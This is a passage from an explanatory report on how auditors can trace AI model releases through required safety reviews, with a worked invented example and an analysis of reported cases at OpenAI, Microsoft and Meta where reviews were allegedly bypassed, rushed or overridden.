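People write less candidly when they expect strangers to read their words. An engineer who would tell a colleague that a launch is reckless may write "some concerns remain" in a file that a court could demand. Her manager may ask her to raise such concerns by phone next time. The company would then have more records but less honest advice, and reviewers would have spent hours on paperwork that could have gone to testing.

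Meta's experience gives company lawyers some reason to encourage this caution. In January 2026, Reuters reported on internal documents that New Mexico's attorney general had obtained for a lawsuit. Reuters said they showed that Mark Zuckerberg had approved minors' access to chatbot companions that safety staff had warned were capable of sexual interactions. Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots* quotes an employee who wrote of having "pushed hard for parental controls". In IBTimes UK's *Zuckerberg Overruled His Own Safety Experts to Keep 'Romantic' AI Chatbots Online*, a Meta spokesman calls the state's account inaccurate and based on selective information.

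But the state found these warnings in ordinary emails and messages, so leaving dissent out of the formal file would not have kept it out of court. Meta's complaint about selective information also supports keeping fuller records. If executives had good reasons for rejecting a warning, a reply written at the time would be far more convincing than a spokesman's denial.

The Challenger engineers were candid. They put their recommendation on charts, faxed the charts to NASA and argued for hours. Managers then left out their objections when summarising the discussion for people who had not been there, and more privacy would not have helped. But these engineers were already willing to speak, so their case doesn't show how many reviewers at an AI company would keep quiet if they had to object in writing.

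A short record would answer much of the objection. Reviewers could argue freely without minutes, and each would then write a few lines saying whether they objected and why. The decision-maker would receive those lines unedited and have to reply. Some reviewers might still soften what they wrote, so the company could also let them send objections anonymously to internal audit or a board committee. In a team of six, though, colleagues would probably guess who had sent one.

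## How an auditor traces a release through the required steps

Tracing means following one chosen release through every step that the policy required and comparing the records with the policy. An auditor who is checking a year of releases would work roughly in this order:

1. Establish which version of the policy was in force for each release.
2. Turn that policy into a list of controls that a yes or a no can answer.
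3. List everything the company released during the year.
4. Choose which releases to trace.
5. Collect the records for each one, from the original systems where possible.
6. Compare the dates and contents of those records with the controls.
7. Classify each deviation, meaning each case in which a control did not work as the policy required.
8. Show the company the draft findings and let it respond.

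The auditor should write the controls before looking at the records. An auditor who already knows that a report came four days late can easily, and in good faith, choose a definition of "launch" that makes the report on time.

### From a policy to a list of controls

The policy in force includes both the published framework and the internal procedure, because deadlines and forms may appear only in the procedure. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) proposes that every completed assessment of a high-risk system produce a package containing the policy version applied, the decision and a hash of each component. Without this package, the auditor must reconstruct the policy from the document system's version history and ask the company to confirm the result in writing.

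Homewood and colleagues compare three ways of measuring compliance with a safety framework. A reviewer can grade each commitment as written, for example as compliant, partly compliant or noncompliant. This is cheap, and outsiders can match the grades to the published text, but two reviewers may read a vague commitment differently. With a control framework, the reviewer tests a random set of yes-or-no checks drawn from the commitments. With a maturity framework, the reviewer places each process on a five-step scale. In their example, a company on the lowest step does little or no forecasting of when models will reach dangerous levels of capability, while one on the third step, often the target, forecasts consistently and uses the results in management decisions.

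A maturity grade can help a board see whether its release process is improving, but it cannot establish whether a particular model had its safety review, because a company with an excellent process can still skip a review once. A grade of "partly compliant" is also too coarse, because it could describe a report that was a day late or one that nobody wrote. An auditor tracing a release should therefore test individual controls instead of assigning a grade. The auditor should test every control for each chosen release, not a random sample of them, because a release with nine of its ten reviews may lack the most important one.

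Amazon's framework is useful to practise on. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes several of its commitments and gives it 75% for its rules on go/no-go decisions, so it is clearer than many. The controls and evidence below are one possible interpretation of those commitments.

| Amazon's commitment | Yes-or-no control | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluation team reports to senior leadership any result above a critical threshold | Did leadership receive every such result before it approved the safeguards? | The full list of results and the dated messages to leadership |
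| Senior leadership approves the safeguards before deployment | Did someone who counts as senior leadership approve them in writing before the first outside user had access? | The approval, the list of who counts, and the server logs |
| Models undergo capability and safeguards evaluations before deployment | Did both evaluations finish before that access, on the version released? | The two reports and the hashes of the tested and released models |
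| If the safeguards cannot manage the risk, Amazon does not deploy until it has added appropriate ones | Did a new test show, before that access, that the added safeguards worked? | The failed test, the change and the new result |

When writing the controls, the auditor will find that the framework leaves some terms undefined. It does not name a committee, so "senior leadership" could mean the chief executive or a much larger group. "Deployment" could mean the public announcement or the first request from the first customer. The auditor should agree on these meanings with the company in advance, preferably using its internal documents, and write them down.

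Proposals differ on who should write the controls. Homewood and colleagues want the company, or a firm it hires, to write them before the review begins. This is efficient because the company knows its own systems, but it lets the company leave out any control it expects to fail. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to define the criteria instead of validating an approach the company has chosen. A workable compromise is for the company to draft the controls and for the auditor to go through the framework line by line and add any that are missing.

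### Starting from the register and starting from the servers

Many companies record each release approval in an approval register. An auditor can pick an entry and ask for the records behind it to check whether the right person gave the approval, after the required reviews and before the launch. This method cannot detect a release that nobody entered in the register.

Accountants have the same problem with unrecorded sales. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of companies listed in the United States. Its sampling standard, *AS 2315*, warns that an auditor cannot find omitted items by sampling the recorded ones. To find unrecorded sales, the auditor can start from the shipping documents and look for each shipment in the accounts.

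A completeness test applies this to releases. The auditor starts from what people outside the approval process actually received and looks for each item in the register. Only this direction can find a bypass that left no paperwork. Several sources can serve as an AI developer's shipping documents:

- deployment logs, which show which model files the servers loaded and when they first answered a user;
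- the public list of models that customers can call, including archived copies of the list;
- the records of partners and cloud companies that offer the model to their own customers;
- the history of feature flags, the switches that turn on a feature for only some users;
- the lists of employees with access to unreleased models.

No single source shows every release. Billing records omit free users, for example, and the public list omits a private trial with one partner. Names can also mislead, because developers sometimes let customers call a model by a general name such as "latest", then put a new model behind that name so that customers don't have to change their software. An auditor who matches names would find one approved release where matching the hashes of the weights might reveal six, five of them unapproved.

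The company usually produces these lists itself, so the auditor has to test them as well. PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the standard on audit evidence, requires auditors to test the accuracy and completeness of information the company produces, or to test the controls over it. For a deployment log, the auditor could look for gaps in the dates and ask a partner when its users first got the model. The partner's answer helps because evidence from a knowledgeable outside source is generally more reliable than evidence from inside the company.

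Some items on the servers will be missing from the register for innocent reasons. A model may have run only in a closed test environment, or the register may list it under an older name. It may also have been exempt, in which case the auditor examines the exemption. The auditor lists the remaining items as probable bypasses.

Even a good completeness test can miss a release that did not go through the company's servers, such as a copy of the weights that an employee handed to a research partner on a drive. Interviews are the best chance of finding one. Homewood and colleagues note that employees sometimes tell a reviewer about problems they have not reported to senior management.

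### How many releases to test

With a full list of releases, the auditor can decide how many to trace. Financial auditors rarely check everything. They set a tolerable rate, the highest rate of deviations they could accept without changing their opinion of the control, and draw a sample large enough to test whether the actual rate exceeds it.

Suppose a developer makes thousands of small changes a year, each of which needs a sign-off. If 5% of them lack one, the chance that 59 randomly chosen changes all have theirs is 0.95^59, or about 4.8%. An auditor who checks 59 changes and finds no deviations, meaning no missing sign-offs, can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below 5%. The PCAOB gives nearly the same example, with 60 items and a tolerable rate of 5%, and says that two or more deviations would probably be too many. Even one deviation leaves the auditor well short of 95%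 confidence, because a sample of 60 would contain one deviation or none about 19% of the time if the true rate were 5%.

Even with this result, the rate could be just below 5%, which would mean almost 100 of 2,000 changes had no sign-off. If the true rate were 1%, a sample of 59 would have only a 45% chance of including even one change without a sign-off. To support a claim that the rate is below 1%, the auditor would need to find no deviations in a sample of 299.

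Major releases are a different problem because there are so few of them. If a developer made 20 releases in a year and 2 lacked a required review, an auditor who picked 5 at random would miss both bad releases 55% of the time (15/20 × 14/19), and so would find at least one only 45% of the time. A sample of 10 raises that chance to 76%. Reaching 95% would require tracing 16 of the 20, so the auditor may as well trace them all.

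The auditor should therefore trace every major release and sample the minor changes. This fits the accounting standards of the PCAOB, which gives a small number of large items as one case for testing everything. Under its sampling standard, auditors must also examine individually any item for which they cannot justify the risk of missing something. The work is manageable, since Gomez and colleagues put major model releases at roughly one every 110 days, or three or four a year.

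At an AI developer, a low rate of deviations from the required steps is reassuring only if the auditor knows which releases deviated. In a financial audit, a 2% error rate may be harmless because the errors add up to a small total. But one unreviewed release of a model that can help build a biological weapon could do more harm than a thousand unreviewed changes to the colour of a button.

Dividing releases into major and minor brings back the problem of who classifies them. If staff have recorded a new model as a minor change, it will only be subject to sampling and the auditor will probably miss it. The auditor should therefore check the whole list of minor changes for warning signs, such as new weights, a new tool or a new group of users, and fully trace any that look suspicious.

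The auditor can do much of this without sampling. For all 2,000 changes, a script can compare the approval date with the date of first access, and the hash of the tested model with the hash of the released one. The PCAOB lists effective automation as another case for testing every item. The auditor can then use sampling only for work that a person has to do, such as reading a report to see whether it addresses the right question.

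Auditors may also pick releases that look risky, such as those that went out just before a competitor's launch or at the end of a quarter. This is a good way to find problems, but it doesn't measure how common they are. If 3 of 6 releases picked this way lacked a review, the auditor can't conclude that half of all releases did.

The choice should also be hard to predict. Homewood and colleagues warn that employees may temporarily change how they work when they expect a review. PCAOB's *Auditing Standard 13*, an older version of its rules on responding to risk, suggests varying the timing of tests, performing some without notice and including some items that auditors would normally consider too small to test. An auditor of releases could ask, without notice, for the complete file on a minor update from the week before.

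### Collecting and comparing the records

The auditor should get records directly from the systems that created them. An approval email from the mail server is better evidence than a copy that the launch manager pasted into a slide. Staff can help the auditor understand a process, but the PCAOB does not accept their answers alone as enough evidence that a control works. If the head of safety says she read the report before the meeting, the auditor still needs a record of it, such as her comments in the file.

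An auditor can spend longer finding the records than reading them. In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) describe an imaginary bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. To investigate, the bank needs to know which version of the model answered the customer, which instructions and settings were active, who had approved them and whether anyone had made an emergency change. In many current systems, they write, this information is scattered across experiment trackers, configuration files, software logs and email threads. They propose a single chronological record that puts approvals and waivers beside the technical events and makes tampering visible, and they have published software for it. If a developer had such a record, an auditor could work out the order of most steps in a release in an afternoon, though someone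 would still have to check that staff had entered everything.

Comparing dates sounds trivial, but the auditor has to choose the right ones. A report has a date on its cover, a date on which someone last edited it and a date on which the reviewers received it. The last is usually the one that matters for a decision. A launch likewise has an announcement, a first request from an outside user and perhaps an earlier trial. The auditor should put all of them in one time zone, because an approval at 6 p.m. in California comes an hour after a launch at 9 a.m. the next day in Tokyo. (Tokyo is 16 hours ahead in summer, so the two look a comfortable night apart and are in fact in the wrong order.)

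An auditor needs to check a record's contents as carefully as its timing. A safeguards report can arrive on time and still cover an earlier version of the model, leave out a tool that customers will have, or end with a question that nobody answered.

A company can automate one of these comparisons. *Loop Engineering* (2026) describes a system in which AI agents write software and each release requires approval for one exact revision of the code. In one of three test releases, the system rejected a reply that contained the approval phrase along with other text, then accepted an exact reply two hours later. When the code later changed, the old approval and test evidence became invalid. Three test releases are little evidence that the system is reliable, but an AI developer could similarly tie approval to the hash of a model's weights. The auditor would then check whether the system blocks releases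 without a matching approval, who can turn off the block and whether anyone has.

### Classifying what went wrong

A deviation can be serious or trivial, and an auditor who reports a missing signature in the same tone as a missing biology test will soon lose the board's attention. Most deviations in release approvals fall into one of these classes:

- A bypass. This class includes releases whose required review finished only after the first outside access.
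- A mismatch, in which the review took place but covered a different model, or the same model with different tools or filters. If the policy requires a review of the version released, a mismatch is also a bypass.
- A failure of authority, in which the approver had no right to approve, perhaps because a delegation had expired.
- An unmet condition that nobody with the right to do so had waived.
- A missing record, in which the step may have taken place but the company cannot show it.

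An override that the policy allows breaks no rule, so it does not belong on the list. The auditor should report it separately, because a board will want to know how often executives reject their reviewers' advice.

Missing records cause the most disputes. Companies often say that the review took place but someone forgot to file the report. The PCAOB tells auditors who cannot test an item to consider why, and ordinarily to count it as a deviation. It also acknowledges that a payment without evidence of approval may have been properly authorised. The auditor should therefore count a missing report as a deviation and describe it as missing, without claiming that the review never took place. If missing reports did not count as deviations, a company could improve its audit results by losing its worst records.

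A deviation's cause matters as well as its class. PCAOB asks whether the deviation came from a misunderstanding, carelessness or a deliberate act, and an irregularity ordinarily calls for a broader look at the rest of the audit. If a team misread a form, the form needs improving, but a manager who hid a launch from the reviewers gives the auditor reason to recheck every release he handled.

The company then sees the draft. Brundage and colleagues want it to have a structured chance to correct factual errors without gaining undue influence over the conclusions. So the company can show that a date is wrong or produce a record the auditor missed, but it can't negotiate the rating. If they still disagree, the auditor can print the company's reply next to the finding and let readers judge.

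### An invented release, traced from start to finish

Northmere is an invented developer, and Heron is its new model. Version 3 of Northmere's framework applies to any model with a high capability for cyberattacks. Before anyone outside the company has access to such a model, the framework requires a finished capabilities report, a finished safeguards report on the version to be released, a recommendation from the safety committee and written approval from the CEO.

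The register entry for Heron lists a launch date of 16 June 2026, a safeguards report from 15 June and approval by the CEO. An auditor who checked only the dates in the register would find nothing wrong. The completeness test finds an earlier date in a partner's access records, so the auditor puts the events in chronological order. All times are in UTC.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Where the auditor found it |
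|---|---|---|
| 4 May | Version 3 of the framework takes effect | Board minutes and a saved copy |
| 29 May | Staff finish the capabilities report, which rates Heron's cyber capability as high | Document history |
| 1 June | Testers begin the safeguard tests on a model file whose hash starts with 7c1e | Test log |
| 8 June | Engineers train the model further so that it refuses fewer harmless questions; the new file's hash starts with b209 | Training log |
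| 10 June, 16:20 | The safety committee recommends release, provided that the final safeguards report confirms the draft | Minutes |
| 11 June, 09:05 | The CEO approves the release | Mail server |
| 11 June, 14:00 | A partner's users send Heron their first requests, and b209 answers | The partner's records and Northmere's deployment log |
| 15 June, 17:30 | Testers finish the safeguards report, which covers 7c1e | Document history |
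| 16 June, 10:00 | Northmere opens Heron to the public, still running b209 | Announcement and deployment log |

The CEO had the authority to approve the release and did so five hours before the first outside user arrived. The capabilities report was on time too. But the safeguards report came more than four days after the first user traffic, and it covered a different file. The committee's condition was also unmet, because no final report existed on 11 June to confirm the draft.

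The mismatch is the worse of the two problems with the report. If the testers had examined b209, Northmere would have had a late but relevant report by the time of the public launch. Instead, the public also received a model whose safeguards nobody had tested. The further training mattered because it changed how often the model refused, and refusals were among the safeguards the testers were measuring.

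The auditor classifies the release as a bypass, not an override, because the CEO went ahead before the committee's condition was met and the framework gives him no power to waive the safeguards report. His email did not mention the condition, and he told the auditor that he had read only the first line of the minutes.

The auditor sends Northmere a draft saying that users made about 52,000 requests before the report was finished. Northmere replies that 14,000 of these came from its own automated checks. The auditor confirms this in the logs and changes the number to 38,000. Northmere also argues that the partner's trial was a pilot under a confidentiality agreement and therefore not a release. The auditor rejects this because the framework covers access by anyone outside the company and has no exception for pilots.

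Gomez and colleagues lay out a sample audit finding with a rating, the finding itself, its impact, a recommendation, management's response and an owner. In that form, the auditor would issue something like this:

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Rating | High |
| Finding | Northmere gave a partner's users access to Heron on 11 June 2026 at 14:00. Staff finished the required safeguards report on 15 June at 17:30, after those users had made about 38,000 requests. The report covers file 7c1e. The partner's users and, from 16 June, the public received file b209, for which Northmere could produce no safeguards report. Both releases were bypasses under version 3 of the framework. |
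| Impact | The CEO approved Heron without knowing how well its safeguards worked. We found no evidence of harm, but we did not test the model and give no opinion on whether it is safe. |
| Recommendation | Test the safeguards on b209 at once, and limit Heron's help with cybersecurity until the results are in. Prevent the servers from loading any file that does not match a finished report. Enter the first outside access in the register as the launch date. |
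| Management response | Northmere accepts the finding about the file and will finish the tests within two weeks. It will install the block before its next release. It does not agree that a partner pilot is a release. |
| Owner | Head of model deployment |

The auditor also looked for a cause. The register's form has a "launch date" field, which the launch manager had filled in from the marketing calendar, as he did for every release. The engineers who trained b209 did not know that a new file needed a new report. Neither explanation suggests concealment, but the launch manager's practice means that every launch date in the register may be wrong. The auditor should rerun the comparison for the whole year with dates from the servers. Gomez and colleagues describe quick reviews of six to eight weeks, which would suit this unplanned work.

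Northmere then has to decide whether to hold back its next model. Homewood and colleagues describe companies that, after a bad review, delay nothing, delay certain actions until they comply in key areas, or delay those actions until they comply everywhere. Delaying for key areas seems right here, because a misfiled organisation chart shouldn't hold up a model, and matching the tested file to the released one is clearly a key area. One version of this option would let the company act only on findings it agrees with. Northmere could then avoid any delay by disputing the findings, so the board should settle the list of key areas before the audit begins.

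### Late approvals, false dates and new rules

A few cases need more judgement than Heron's.

An approval signed after launch is a deviation even if it is honest, for example if the CEO was on a plane and signed the next day with the true date. A sensible policy would make an exception for emergencies. When attackers are using a flaw in a live model, the company may need to replace the model within the hour, so the policy would allow this and require approval within, say, two days. The auditor then checks that the policy had this exception at the time, that the emergency was real and that the approval met the deadline. If the company used the exception for eight of its twenty releases, its use has become routine.

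Backdating is much more serious than signing late, because someone who signs on 17 June and writes 10 June has created a false record. To check for it, the auditor can look at the document's version history, the mail server, and what the document mentions. For example, an auditor can see without forensic analysis that there is a problem with a report dated 10 June that cites a test from 14 June. The PCAOB does not expect auditors to be experts in authenticating documents, but they must do further work when something suggests that a document may not be genuine, or when two sources conflict.

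Before treating a wrong date as deliberate, the auditor should rule out innocent explanations. Minutes usually carry the date of the meeting, even if the secretary wrote them up later, and a template may insert the date on which someone first opened the file. If the false date was deliberate, the auditor should stop relying on other records from the same person until a separate source confirms them.

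Hashes offer limited protection against backdating. *Arya Forge* (2026), which describes a system for approving financial training data, notes that its checks detect changes from the recorded hashes but do not prove that an approval was correct when someone recorded it. If a manager writes a false date and then computes the hash, the record will still pass the check. To guard against this, the hash has to reach the auditor, or someone else outside the manager's control, on the day of the approval.

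A policy change a few days before a release is harder to judge because the release may still comply with the written rules. Suppose Northmere's framework required two outside tests until 8 June, when version 4 reduced the requirement to one, and Heron had undergone one. The release would have complied with the rules in force on the day of the decision.

The timing alone proves little, because a company that revises its policy as often as Anthropic did in the first half of 2026 will make some revisions near a launch by chance. The auditor should trace the release against both versions of the policy. If Heron passes both, the amendment made no difference to it. If it passes only the new one, the auditor should find out who first proposed the change and when, whether the people who approved it had the authority to, and whether they knew that a model's release depended on it. A draft from January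 would suggest an ordinary revision that happened to arrive in June, while a request from Heron's launch manager on 5 June would suggest that the company changed the rule because the model could not meet it.

In that second case, the release complied with the relaxed rule, so the auditor still can't call it a bypass. The auditor should report that the company relaxed the rule three days after the launch team asked, and that the control is badly designed if a launch team can get a rule relaxed so easily. This finding should go to the board, which may have approved version 4 without being told about Heron. A waiting period would prevent most such cases. If any amendment that loosens a requirement took effect only after 60 days, or applied only to models whose testing had not yet begun, a launch team would gain nothing by asking for one in the last week.

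## Releases reported to have skipped or rushed a required review

Northmere's auditor could read the server logs and the CEO's email, but outsiders examining real releases have mostly had to rely on former employees, court filings and journalists. In these accounts, a "skipped" review may mean any of four things.

| | What happened | Did the company break a rule? |
|---|---|---|
| **Bypass** | A covered release went ahead without a required review | Yes |
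| **Claimed exemption** | Someone said the release needed no review | Only if the claim was wrong and the release went ahead anyway |
| **Override** | Reviewers advised against the release, and someone entitled to reject their advice did so | No, though the decision may still have been a bad one |
| **Rushed review** | The review finished before the release but had too little time to be reliable | Only if the policy set a minimum time or scope |

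An auditor may have to reclassify a release as new evidence arrives. For example, an apparent override is a bypass if the person who rejected the advice had no authority to do so.

### The board that Microsoft and OpenAI shared

Several of the reported cases involve the Deployment Safety Board, a joint Microsoft and OpenAI body that reviewed powerful models. Microsoft (2023) described it in a paper for the British government's AI safety summit. The two companies established the board's processes in 2021 and together defined capability thresholds. A model that reached a threshold needed a review before its first release or "downstream deployment", which presumably means its use in a product such as Microsoft's search engine, Bing.

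For each review, staff prepared detailed documents on how they had identified, measured and managed the model's risks, including tests in which people tried to make it misbehave. Microsoft then ran a separate review of the model inside the product, where the company could add further safeguards and measure their effect.

Microsoft's description doesn't specify whether both companies had to agree, what happened if one objected, or whether a small trial counted as a first release. AGORA's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response (Microsoft)* (2023), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, dates the paper to 26 October 2023. The reported incidents began about a year earlier, so an auditor would need the board's rules as they stood in 2022.

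### GPT-4 in India

In April 2026 the New Yorker published a long investigation of OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. According to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026), the investigation drew on memos compiled by OpenAI staff, including Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei, who later left to found AI companies.

Microsoft tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India without clearance from the joint board, according to a summary of the investigation by Madhyamam, an Indian news outlet. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test.

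Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw first told the New York Times that the tests had not involved GPT-4, but the company later confirmed that they had. Madhyamam places the confirmation after the New Yorker's article, though this timing is somewhat uncertain because the outlet was summarising other people's reporting. The Times had reported in 2024 that a group of OpenAI insiders warned of "a culture of recklessness and secrecy", according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*.

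According to Madhyamam, Microsoft confirmed the use of GPT-4, but the claim that the test lacked approval still depends on the New Yorker's reporting. If that reporting is right, the test was a bypass. Microsoft could hardly call it an override, because nothing public gives either partner the right to reject the advice of the board they share.

Microsoft's 2023 paper lists GPT-4 among the models that the joint board reviewed. The review could still have been bypassed at first, since the board may have reviewed GPT-4 after the Indian test and before the wider launch. An auditor who only looked for GPT-4 in the board's register would miss such a bypass. The auditor also has to compare the approval date with the date the model first answered a user in India.

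It is less clear who knew about the test. Madhyamam reports that OpenAI's leadership did not learn of it at the time, that Tasha McCauley, a director, heard of it informally after a board meeting, and that Altman had not mentioned it during the meeting. But if OpenAI advised against the test, someone there knew it was planned. Altman's silence matters mainly if he already knew about the test, so an auditor would want to know who at OpenAI sent that advice and when. Jacob Hilton, a researcher, said the incident was "kind of completely ignored".

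A completeness test of the models that Bing's servers loaded in 2022 would have caught this release. Some of the evidence was public. *Microsoft Seems To Have Quietly Tested Bing AI in India Months Ago* (Al-Sibai, February 2023) reported that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had pointed out signs that Microsoft was testing the chatbot in India at the end of 2022 and that it was already behaving badly. *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* (Mollman, 2023) also reported that the chatbot had unsettled users months before its official launch.

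An outsider could tell from these traces that a chatbot was live, but not which model it used, and Microsoft's initial denial was about the model. Only the deployment logs or the hash of the model's weights could have shown which model it was.

Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, defended testing on real users, telling Axios in February 2023 that "you can't build the perfect product in a lab". He is right that users do things no tester thinks of, but that is a reason to hold a small trial before a large launch. The joint board could have reviewed the trial before it began.

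### Three features and one approval

The joint board also appears in a dispute about what Altman told OpenAI's directors. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, DeepLearning.AI's summary of a book excerpt by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, he told them in the winter of 2022 that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, but Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one.

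The discrepancy between one approval and three could have an innocent explanation. The joint board might have approved all three in principle and only one in final form, or Altman might have repeated what a subordinate told him. Toner said on a podcast in 2024 that Altman "could always come up with some kind of innocuous-sounding explanation" when the directors had concerns (Fortune, 2024). Because such an explanation may also be true, directors should ask for the documents. Altman gave the New Yorker several on-the-record interviews, but according to Pixel Envy's *The New Yorker Profiles Sam Altman*, a blog post about the article, he seemed unable to remember much about the accusations against him.

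Hagey's account describes a false assurance to the people whose job was to oversee the CEO, which is serious whether or not any user received an unapproved feature. Even if it is accurate, the account doesn't establish a bypass, because OpenAI may have held the other two enhancements back until the joint board approved them, or never released them. To find out, an auditor would look up when each enhancement first reached a user.

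An auditor or director can test the assurance by asking to see the decision records, because three approvals should have left three. This takes very little effort, and directors could do it for every release that a CEO describes as controversial.

Toner also said that the directors learned about ChatGPT's November 2022 launch on Twitter. They therefore couldn't oversee the launch, but it bypassed a required review only if the model behind ChatGPT had reached one of the joint board's thresholds, or if some other rule required a review that OpenAI didn't carry out.

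### Whether GPT-4 Turbo was exempt

In May 2026 the jury in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI watched a recorded deposition by Mira Murati, the company's former chief technology officer. Murati testified under oath that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model for release without the safety board's review (Harrison Dupré, *Under Threat of Perjury*, 2026). Asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, she answered "no". She had checked with Jason Kwon, the general counsel, and found that what he and Altman were saying "were not the same thing" (Shopifreaks, *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath*, 2026).

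Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, went further. He contended that Altman released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it needed none, according to Piedmont Exedra, a Californian news site. Even if this is the model that Murati meant, the two accounts differ on whether the review was bypassed. Her testimony is evidence that Altman gave her a false assurance, but she caught it, and the model may then have had a proper review. Only Molo claims that the model was released unreviewed, and a lawyer's contention is not evidence.

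Molo also put his version of events to an expert witness named Schizer, who said a board could not accept such conduct. But Schizer assumed that Molo would prove the facts, so his answer isn't evidence for them.

In response to the lawsuit, OpenAI argued that Musk was primarily trying to undermine a competitor of his own AI company, xAI, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Tabios (2026) reported in *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* that the jury rejected his suit. The case was about OpenAI's change from a nonprofit into a business, so the verdict doesn't establish whether what Murati said about the safety board is true.

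Press accounts of the trial also need checking against the transcript. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* reports that Murati testified that Altman was "creating chaos", while Bloomberg reports that she used the same words about Musk.

There was a plausible case for exempting GPT-4 Turbo, since it was an update of a model that the joint board had already reviewed. But according to Microsoft, the board's reviews depended on capability thresholds, which a general counsel may not be qualified to judge. Even if Kwon had said exactly what Altman reported, an auditor would still need to check whether the legal department had the authority to exempt a model.

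Murati checked the claimed exemption with the person who had supposedly granted it, and that one conversation revealed the discrepancy. An auditor would also ask for the exemption in writing and look for GPT-4 Turbo in the joint board's register, which would settle Molo's contention as well.

### One week or nine days for GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, a few months after it published the first version of its Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI Promised to Make its AI Safe* (2024), a Washington Post article reprinted in the Sun Journal, reports that some members of the safety team felt pressure to rush the new tests to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before testing began, and testers did the evaluations in one week despite complaints from employees. "We basically failed at the process," one of three anonymous sources told the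 newspaper.

Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, cites sources who said that staff had nine days to test the model's safety before launch. The two accounts may not conflict, since the tests could have taken seven of the nine days. The classification would be the same either way.

A member of the preparedness team, who defended OpenAI anonymously, agreed that the tests took one week. He said this was enough time to complete them, but that the timing had been "squeezed" and it was "just not the best way to do it". Lindsey Held, a spokesperson, said OpenAI "didn't cut corners on our safety process" but recognised that the launch had been stressful. She said the company had at first held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work, and would allow more time in future.

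On this evidence, OpenAI rushed GPT-4o's review but did not skip it, since even the critics describe tests before the launch. Many of the employees who objected expected the model to pass.

OpenAI had prepared for the short schedule. The team practised the tests for weeks beforehand and booked human evaluators in several cities. In April the team agreed with Murati and other leaders that OpenAI would launch an earlier, already tested version of GPT-4o if the results were alarming. This fallback was a good idea because a bad result wouldn't have forced anyone to choose between an unsafe model and a cancelled launch. An auditor should check whether the team had written down in advance what would count as alarming. Otherwise people would have to make that judgement under pressure, after they had already been invited to the launch party.

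A test can finish on time and still be too short. Suppose testers take 60 hours on average to find a weakness in a safeguard, and are equally likely to find it in each hour until they do. A team that works for 40 hours has about a 49% chance of finding it (1 − e^(−40/60)), and a team that works for 120 hours has about an 86% chance, but both could truthfully report that they completed the test.

More testers can make up for some of the lost days, since three people working 40 hours each put in as many hours as one person working 120. Reading the results and thinking about them is harder to speed up. OpenAI warned its Safety Advisory Group that the group would have limited time for this. The auditor should therefore measure both how long the tests took and how long the group had the final results before it made its recommendation.

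An auditor can detect a rushed review by comparing the test plan with what the testers did and looking for tests that they dropped or shortened. The auditor can also have someone repeat a few of the tests on the released model with more time. If the longer tests find serious problems that the original ones missed, the review was inadequate, even if it broke no rule.

### Meta's AI companions

The messages that New Mexico's attorney general obtained from Meta suggest an override. Reuters reported in January 2026 that the state alleges Meta "rejected the recommendations of its integrity staff" and that Mark Zuckerberg drove the decision. As chief executive, he presumably had the authority to reject the advice. If so, nobody evaded a review, though that does not excuse the decision.

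To confirm an override, an auditor has to show that the recommendation and the decision concerned the same feature, and the filing covers several. Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, wrote in January 2024 that he did not think it "advisable or defensible" to create romantic companions that represented people under 18 for adults to use. Antigone Davis, the global safety head, wanted to block adults from creating them because "it sexualizes minors". The Western Journal, a partisan American site that relayed the Guardian's reporting, quotes both messages. Both objections concern what adults may create, so they can't show that Zuckerberg went against advice on which companions teenagers may use.

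The evidence on teenagers' use is better. According to an internal summary from February 2024, described in Storyboard18's *Mark Zuckerberg overruled safety teams on teen access to sexualized AI chatbots*, Zuckerberg thought companions should be less restricted than the safety teams proposed, but still wanted to block sexually explicit conversations for younger teenagers. Messages from March 2024 suggest that he opposed parental controls. Nick Clegg, then a senior executive, had warned that sexualised conversations could become a dominant use among teenagers.

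However, Zuckerberg wrote none of the disclosed messages. They contain other people's accounts of his views, and a view expressed in a meeting is not necessarily the final decision. Meta spokesman Andy Stone accused the state of "cherry-picking documents to paint a flawed and inaccurate picture".

New Mexico later won a jury trial against Meta under consumer protection law, according to Bloomberg Law's *New Mexico AG Slams Meta’s Threat to Exit Over Age Verification* (2026). The verdict concerned Meta's conduct towards consumers and does not by itself establish who overruled whom on chatbots.

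An auditor with access to both the recommendations and the final decisions could have made this comparison in early 2024, without waiting for a lawsuit.

Employees may also object without making a recommendation. Communications Today, reprinting a New York Times report, describes documents in which Microsoft's ethicists and other employees warned that a planned chatbot could spread disinformation and weaken critical thinking. Microsoft launched the Bing chatbot in February 2023. Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat’s unhinged responses* relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had also warned Microsoft about "inaccurate or bizarre" answers. An auditor could call the launch an override only if the ethicists or OpenAI had a formal role in reviewing it. If they did not, Microsoft ignored good advice from people whose approval it did not need, and the auditor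 should ask why its process gave them no role.

### Where the evidence comes from

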